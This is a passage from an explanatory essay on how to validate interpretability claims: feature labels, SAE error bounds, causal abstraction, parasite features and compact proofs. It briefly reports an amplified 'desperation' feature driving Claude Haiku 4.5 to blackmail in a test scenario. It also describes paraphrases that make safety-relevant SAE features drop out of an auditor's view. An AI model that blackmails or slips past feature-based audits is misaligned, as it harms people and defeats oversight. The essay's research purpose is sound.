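The figure of 1.8 depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing part of a vector shortens it, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it afterward. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5, but also gives the misleading direction v an output of 5. Only one direction in this tiny network affects the output, so h₃ and v point the same way once their disconnected parts are removed. The check therefore rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it.

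Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component that consistently moves the model's preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

The deeper dispute is over whether to call such directions illusions. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about how networks distribute information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the coordinates lets v play the role of h₃. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. The more cautious reading seems right for someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention. A successful patch isn't enough to establish that the model uses the direction, and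 the claim needs further evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole component.

### Short labels on fixed units

A direction that passes all these tests still needs a name. The short labels that language models write for neurons and SAE features are more expressive than attributions but less expressive than free text. A label can name any concept that English has words for, but it describes one fixed unit, usually in a few words. It can't describe how several units combine, or a plan with several steps.

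Short labels are easy to test in bulk, and many do badly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the GPT-4-generated neuron descriptions that had scored best on the original researchers' own measure. When a description predicted activity, the neuron was active 64% of the time, and the descriptions predicted only half of the cases in which the neurons were active.

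The original measure missed this because it used just ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but "2001" will rarely turn up in five random texts, so the score will usually be perfect. The paper also found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. One of its tests involved copying a neuron's value between prompts that ask for the year after a given year.

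Another useful test is to write new text from the label and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature labelled as instructions for web development. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, and a better description was code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

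A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features labelled by human experts and found that 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. Across two models, 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label still left the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. The usual scores can't reveal this, because they measure only whether a label predicts when its own feature is active. McCann proposes a harder test, in which the label must distinguish texts that activate its feature but not a similar one from texts that do the reverse.

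Labels can miss differences that matter for behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both look like "green". When the model answers a question about the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changes its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature connects to later features about web colour codes, and when the question asks for the code for green, suppressing it changes the answer to the code for blue.

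Anthropic then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked its model Claude Opus 4.7 which one in each group would affect the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the output words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355, still far from reliable. The problem also arises with features that matter for safety. Several features seemed to represent "desperation", but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it.

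### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

The most favourable recent evidence about labels comes from neurons. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large open-weight language model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways.

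For detection, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, though, because the label "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to Denver. Two neurons with the same label could also both score well.

The simulation test is much harder. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This result is valuable because it connects the label to the model's output, which detection does not.

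The score applies only where a neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues have some reason to focus there, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But that is an average, so weak activations could still matter a great deal on a few inputs.

For input synthesis, agents wrote text from the descriptions, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. The web-development label above would have failed this test, but an incomplete label could still pass. For example, one neuron in the study has a main Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode. Text written from a label that mentions only Colorado might activate it very strongly, even though the label omits tornadoes.

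These results are much better than earlier ones. In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in another Qwen model have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that such percentages depend heavily on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

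Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the target model, whereas an SAE or transcoder feature belongs to a second network that imitates it. But features and neurons may overlap more than this suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that in the late layers of 13 transcoders, a substantial fraction of active features closely matched single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which makes it harder to treat them as facts about the target model rather than the imitating network.

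### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

A replacement network, such as an SAE or transcoder, can tell us about the target model only to the extent that it behaves like the target. Researchers usually check this by averaging the error over ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove a limit on the error for every activation in a stated set 𝓗. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model on 𝓗 if, for every activation H in the set,

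‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ  (for a sparse autoencoder)

‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞ ≤ δ  (for a transcoder, TC)

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. So an SAE is δ-equivalent if no coordinate of its reconstruction is ever off by more than δ, and a transcoder is δ-equivalent if no coordinate of its output ever differs from the MLP's by more than δ.

To construct 𝓗 for a sentence, Ladner and Althoff run paraphrases of it through the model and record the activation at one chosen word. 𝓗 is the smallest box containing all these activations, with each coordinate ranging from its lowest recorded value to its highest. The box contains infinitely many activations, including many that no paraphrase produced.

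The verifier joins the model's computation and the replacement's into a single network that outputs their difference, then bounds that output. This can give a much tighter bound than bounding the two outputs separately. For example, suppose h is a single coordinate ranging from 1 to 3, with MLP(h) = 2h and TC(h) = 1.9h. The MLP's output lies between 2 and 6 and the transcoder's between 1.9 and 5.7, so separate bounds only show that the difference is at most 6 − 1.9 = 4.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1h, which proves a bound of δ = 0.3.

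Real networks are not linear, so the verifier replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line plus a margin of error wide enough to cover the true curve. The resulting bound is always valid but may be larger than necessary. Repeated queries with different values of δ narrow down the smallest bound the verifier can prove. Searching the box for activations that produce large errors gives an error that actually occurs, so the true worst case lies between that error and the proven bound.

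The proof requires little computing power. GPT-2's SAE has 24,576 features for 768 coordinates, but the verifier can reduce this wide layer to a small matrix once it has bounded the features. The proof for a typical sentence took 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical bound below 1, comparable to how much paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. The gap grew in later layers. The errors found by the search also grew, so loose bounds alone don't explain the larger gap.

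### What survives a paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff also measured whether the same features stay active when the wording changes. They listed the 20 most active features before and after the change, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number of distinct features across the two. The table gives the results for the worst layer of each replacement network.

| Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
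|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5B SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For the GPT-2 SAE, 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features survive, and 0.05 means that about two do. These are worst-case figures, found by searching the whole box around the paraphrases for the most damaging activation. That activation may not be one that any actual sentence produces, so the figures don't measure the effect of swapping a synonym.

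The paper's main example has the same limitation. Ladner and Althoff replace "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, then find a point in the resulting box where all four biological features drop out of the SAE's top eight. An auditor relying on those features would miss the danger at that point, but the example doesn't show that the reworded request itself would fool anyone.

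Ladner and Althoff narrowed the gap by retraining the SAE with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors as well as the error on ordinary text. This reduced the proven bound by roughly 90% on GPT-2's layer 6. The SAE also became sparser, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74, but it reconstructed ordinary text slightly less well. The new bound is still loose. Its median was about 50, while the box of inputs typically extended only 0.7 in either direction from its centre.

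The same calculation can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values each feature can take in the box. The guarantee holds if fewer than 20 other features can reach that feature's lowest value. Even after retraining, only 2–3 of the original 20 features met this condition.

The SAE may not be at fault, because GPT-2 changed its own next-word prediction on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. When the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should change too. Stability alone is also not enough, since an SAE that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap score and reveal nothing about the model. This is why Ladner and Althoff bound the error as well as the overlap.

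The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. The researchers build each layer's box from recorded activations and don't prove that the previous layer's output always stays inside it. Chaining the proofs would require every box to contain everything the previous layer could produce. For GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small. This matters for anyone who links replacement networks from many layers into one graph.

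Finally, the proofs don't cover the labels. The dictionary may lack a feature for what an auditor most needs to see, and its existing features may be mislabeled. If someone swapped the labels "cellular processes" and "cultural practices", every bound Ladner and Althoff proved would stay the same.

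## Circuits: testing a proposed mechanism by intervention

A label describes one neuron or direction on its own. A circuit claim describes which components take part in a behaviour, what each one computes, and what it passes to the others. The two loan classifiers that shared a minimal sufficient set both depend on income and record, but one adds the two values and the other subtracts them, a difference that only a claim about the mechanism can express.

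Researchers can test each connection in a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. But first they have to decide where in the network each part of the mechanism sits, and that choice can matter as much as the mechanism itself.

### An algorithm, a map and matched interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It has three ingredients:

- an algorithm, written as a few variables and a rule for computing each one
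- a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables
- agreement under matched interventions, so that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network lead to the same output

The last ingredient is there because many different algorithms can give the same answers when nobody interferes with them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. With on/off inputs, an algorithm for this is:

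B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Here is a small network, adapted from theirs, that does the task:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄

The sum p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. The output y is 0 for "same" and 0.01 for "different". The proposed map sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 when y = 0.

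An interchange intervention tests this map by patching. The researcher patches some activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base, and makes the matching replacement in the algorithm. This table shows a test of the claim that h₁ and h₂ together hold B₁:

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
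| Source (1,1,1,0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Base, with h₁, h₂ and B₁ from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm both switch to "same". This is a demanding test because both original runs gave "different", so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would have failed.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The map is right on all 256 pairs here. A rival claim that h₁ alone holds B₁ would pass the test in the table, since h₂ is 0 in both runs, but it would be right on only 176 pairs, or 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

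Trained networks seldom score 100%. Geiger and colleagues observe that one can always write a more complicated algorithm that fits the network better by copying its mistakes. The simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us identify the network's mistakes, such as treating a mismatched pair as matched. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating such variables, points out that high accuracy supports a map only on the pairs that researchers tested.

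A related test, causal scrubbing, makes swaps that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is right. In the equality algorithm, h₁ and h₂ matter only for whether the first pair matches, so replacing their values for (1,0) with their values for (0,1) should not change the output. It stays the same, because p is 1 for both pairs. Researchers make every swap that the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains, so a vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps.

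### Variables spread across many neurons

The example is unusually tidy because each variable has its own pair of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the equality task, researchers could not match the algorithm to any groups of neurons. The researchers found a match once they rotated the coordinates of the activations, so that a variable could be a direction across many neurons.

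The general method uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of coordinates. Researchers apply φ to the base and source activations, swap the chosen coordinates, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the run continue. Distributed alignment search learns φ by training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes keeping the network frozen while an optimiser adjusts a rotation until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs. Training therefore directly optimises the score that researchers later present as evidence.

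Agreement under interventions also doesn't show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that locating the variables requires a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each variable has a separate block of coordinates.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to propose an algorithm first, whereas attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, represent a mechanism using learned features. These features usually come from a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement network that reads the input to the MLP at each layer and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. For a single prompt, the graph shows the active features as nodes, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later nodes and to the scores of possible next tokens.

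The transcoder's predictions are never perfect, so the graph includes error nodes. Each one holds the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one, and adding it back makes the graph's output match the target model's on that prompt. In the earlier example, MLP(h) = 2h and TC(h) = 1.9h. At h = 3, the true output is 6, the transcoder gives 5.7, and the error node supplies the missing 0.3. The total is exact, but the graph doesn't explain where the 0.3 came from. If we change h to 1 and keep the error node at 0.3, the graph gives 1.9 + 0.3 = 2.2, while the target model gives 2.

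An exact match on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the graph will predict interventions correctly. Researchers have to test those predictions on the target model, as they did when they replaced "Texas" with "California" in Claude Haiku 3.5. The graph also doesn't explain why attention, which moves information between tokens, links one token to another, because the transcoder replaces only the MLPs.

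One way to check the method is to try it on a mechanism researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, which completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for that one prompt, then studied the most influential features on about a hundred prompts with different starting years. The transcoder's token accuracy was only 59%, so the graph's error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, matter to the result.

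The graph did include relevant features. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" was most active just before late years in texts full of dates, including a year in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output barely depended on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features worked more like entries in a lookup table. One affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and another only for starting years from 6 to 14. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found features with no obvious counterpart in the earlier study, such as one that promotes even years after odd ones and is active before the second half of phrases like "pros and cons".

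The method found task-related features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the mechanism it suggests looks more like a collection of special cases than a general comparison. GPT-2 may work that way, or the transcoder may split a general mechanism into pieces because it has to use few features at a time. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may also have included distracting ones. Its analysis measured how features contribute to the output but did not intervene on GPT-2, so it can't show whether GPT-2 itself uses special cases or a general comparison.

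### Any network, any algorithm

Rotations can only find variables that lie along straight directions, and some networks seem to encode information in more complicated ways. It is therefore tempting to allow more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

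- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- From every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but seems to hold in practice. The small equality network breaks the second assumption, because (0,0) and (1,1) both give h₁ = h₂ = 0. Since x₁ can't be recovered from the hidden layer, no map could match that layer to an algorithm that stores x₁.

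The proof builds a lookup table into the map φ. The inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ maps the hidden state of input n to (n, n). The first coordinate represents the algorithm's variable, and the second represents everything else. Each coordinate uniquely identifies the input, so the variable's value can be looked up in the table from the first coordinate alone.

With input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (7, 3), a code that no real input has. The map has to turn this code back into a hidden state, and we are still free to choose which one. Because the code identifies both the base and the source, we can calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap. We therefore define φ⁻¹ to send (7, 3) to an unused hidden state from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are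 enough of them that no two codes need to share one.

Doing this for every mixed code gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. With sixteen inputs, the table would need 240 such entries. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer to also cover interventions on several variables. The network itself contributes little, since it only has to keep its inputs distinct and turn suitable hidden states into outputs.

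### Aligning a model that can't do the task

A proof that such a map exists doesn't imply that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps made of reversible neural networks. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on the equality task when applied to small networks with random weights.

They also used the name-completion task from the GPT-2 patching experiment, where the model has to name whoever receives the milk. The proposed algorithm has a single binary variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet the researchers could align the algorithm with all of them. With random weights, the alignment reached 100% for every model size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network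 solves the task. A random model can't solve it, so the map must have supplied the ability.

Training does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees exists. One algorithm for the equality task stores the whole first object instead of a comparison, and even flexible maps reached only about 50% accuracy on this algorithm. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on the examples it was trained on. This suggests that it had memorised the answers, as the construction in the proof also does.

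The dilemma in the title follows from these results. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, they can confirm anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. Researchers had faced the same problem when deciding how powerful a probe to allow.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

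Even with simple maps, several incompatible mechanisms can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list almost all the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0. These methods have different intermediate steps, so the claim that the network uses one contradicts the claim that it uses the other.

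Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first strategy is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for where it fits in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

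The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two subnetworks that differ by a single connection count as separate circuits. But both algorithms passed perfectly, and they would still conflict if similar circuits were counted as one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement for an algorithm. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

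Preferring the simplest circuit also failed to identify a unique one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. They also consider dropping the requirement for a unique explanation, since several may be equally good for predicting and controlling a model. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model on familiar inputs, but less so for an auditor, because two mechanisms that have given the same results on every test so far may give different results on an important untested input.

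### Restricting the map, and parasite features

The most common reply to the dilemma is to restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. The theorem then no longer applies, and random models are much harder to align. On the name-completion task, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also registers the subject's gender but doesn't use it to choose the verb. Suppose its hidden state has two coordinates, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The model chooses "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so n = −1 for both.

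Now let the alignment map be

z₁ = g

z₂ = n − g

and swap z₁ from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence. The base has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = −1 − (−1) = 0. After the swap z₁ = 1, and converting back gives g = 1 and n = z₂ + g = 1. The model now predicts "the man are", as if feminine subjects took plural verbs. The model contains no such link, which comes entirely from the −g in the definition of z₂. With the plain map z₁ = g and z₂ = n, the same swap would leave the verb alone.

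Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever two such directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found by patching is a special case in which the steering direction was dormant. A parasite feature can also use a steering direction that is active in ordinary runs.

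It is implausible that gender controls verb number, but parasite features can also resemble plausible mechanisms. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model uses a carry variable, then replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded, and many researchers would have accepted that result without further tests.

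Further checks suggest that the success was spurious. Deleting the two-dimensional plane that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated. The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal shifted the answer by ten. For subject–verb agreement in number, which is a real feature, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. The carry direction could also shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry variable should not do.

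### What held-out tests and random networks catch

Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike its training data. In the original name experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random model, even with the complex map. The trained model still reached perfect accuracy with that map and fairly high accuracy with a linear one. This is strong evidence that the perfect scores on random models came from memorising names, and that the trained model contains something more general.

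Held-out tests do not detect parasite features, because a link between two directions works just as well on new sentences. The verb and carry results both came from held-out test sets.

Comparison with random networks would have exposed the name results at once, but it has a similar gap. A parasite feature relies on directions that training has produced, so a random network may well lack it, and the comparison would then make the false result look more convincing. Ablation and checking where ordinary inputs lie are better suited to this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends other comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy, because each rules out a different alternative. Without a proof, which the next section discusses, a circuit claim needs several of these tests.

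### Expressiveness hidden in the map

All these failures come from the alignment map, a part of the explanation that readers rarely see. The published claim might be "the model stores whether the giver was named first", which is one yes/no variable. Researchers test this claim together with the map, which can be far more expressive than the claim. A rotation of a 1,000-dimensional activation has about half a million adjustable numbers, and a reversible neural network can contain a lookup table. An explanation that combines a simple mechanism with a complicated map is therefore not simple, and a high score may mostly reflect what the map can do.

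One remedy is to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Maps of one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model itself improved at the task. The linear result is therefore informative about the model, while the eight-layer result is almost worthless as evidence. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that these results favour the linear account but say they can't justify it formally.

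Stating the map as explicitly as the algorithm also helps. In the small equality network, the whole map for B₁ is "h₁ equals h₂", which a reader can check against the weights.

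## Compact proofs: turning a mechanism into a guarantee

Interventions test a circuit claim only on the inputs researchers try. A compact proof uses the claimed mechanism to calculate a guarantee about the network's performance over every possible input. If the claim is accurate, the calculation should take much less computation than running the network on all those inputs, and the guarantee should be close to the network's true performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a transformer small enough that they could also run it on every input and compare its true performance with the guarantee.

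### A transformer that finds the largest number

The Max-of-K task is to read K whole numbers and output the largest. The main experiments used four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained it from 151 random seeds, and the resulting models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

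The attention head gives each of the four numbers in the sequence a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. Analysis of one model revealed a simple algorithm. The attention score rises by about 1.236 each time a number increases by 1. Weights are proportional to e^score, so a number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1. The head then copies what it attends to, so attending to 50 mainly raises the model's score for the answer 50. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number around the attention head to the output. Measurements on all 151 models fit this description.

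The hardest sequences are those like (50, 49, 49, 49). The 50 gets a weight of 3.44/(3.44 + 3) ≈ 0.53, and the three 49s share the other 0.47. When the model attends only to one number, it scores that number about 21.7 points above a typical alternative. Based on these average figures, 50 should beat 49 by roughly (0.53 − 0.47) × 21.7, which is only about 1.5 points using the unrounded weights.

### A proof as a calculation

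Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number b. The argument shows that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues compared proofs by length, measured as the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and by tightness, measured as b divided by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 is a very short proof, but its guarantee is useless. Running the model on all 16.8 million sequences gives the exact accuracy, but it takes an enormous amount of computation and requires no understanding of the model.

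| Proof | Number of cases grows with | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | fourth power of the vocabulary | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | cube of the vocabulary | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | square of the vocabulary | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Take the sequence (12, 7, 50, 30). Replacing the 7 with another 12, or the 12 with another 7, gives simpler sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all these simpler sequences, in every order, it is also right on the original. The program therefore needs to check only about 64³ combinations. The guarantee falls to 95.3% because the program counts the original as wrong if the model fails on any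 of the simpler sequences, even when the model gets the original right.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more of the mechanism. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, whatever the last number is. The program can therefore group them and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

The program also has to bound some parts of the model separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose one part contributes 5 points when y = 0 and none when y = 1, and another does the reverse. The total is always 5, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0, because each minimum uses a different y. If a part depends mostly on y, the program can move its average for each y into the other part before taking minimums, which recovers the full 5 points in this example. On the real models, this trick raised the average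 guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

All three proofs are about the same models. The missing 30 points are cases the shorter calculation could not settle, so the lower figure doesn't mean the models are less accurate than the brute-force proof indicates.

### Do shorter proofs require more understanding?

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the sub-cubic proof, and ran them on all 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. To measure understanding, they counted how many numbers someone would still have to read off the model after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. The count is 2³⁰ for brute force (64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences), about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, and about 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proof.

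Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter. Some of this correlation is expected, since going through fewer cases reduces both the length of a proof and the amount it leaves unexplained. Comparing proofs of similar length gives better evidence. Several strategies assume that attention scores depend only on a number's size, and their guarantees were tighter for models where this assumption was more accurate. The relationship was clearest for one type of strategy, where it accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

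The proofs establish the models' accuracy and support the mechanism only indirectly. Brute force proves a higher accuracy without relying on any mechanism. A short proof with a tight guarantee is evidence for the mechanism because a badly wrong account would be unlikely to produce one. Requiring a short proof also addresses a problem with the alignment maps in the previous section. A researcher could still hide a lookup table in the map, but checking its entries would lengthen the proof accordingly. Compact proofs therefore test an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out.

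### Structureless noise

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small parts of the network's computation that fit no known pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these parts do as much harm as they could. For example, a hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs will typically add up to about 1, but if nobody can prove that the signs are random, the proof has to allow for a total of 10.

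The direct path in the Max-of-K model causes this problem. Its entries are about 2.5 in size, larger than the 1.5-point margin on (50, 49, 49, 49), but in practice they rarely change the answer. When the researchers approximated the direct path and bounded the remaining error crudely, the average guarantee fell to about 0.0003%. A more careful bound brought it back to 63%.

Errors also compound when one part of the network feeds into another. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. A simple approximation of the product is very accurate, but calculating the product first takes work that a shorter proof would avoid. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation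 of why such errors don't build up in practice.

### Modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K transformer has no MLP, and MLPs are harder to compress because of their ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked their description by running the MLP on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP turns those inputs into those outputs.

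The MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

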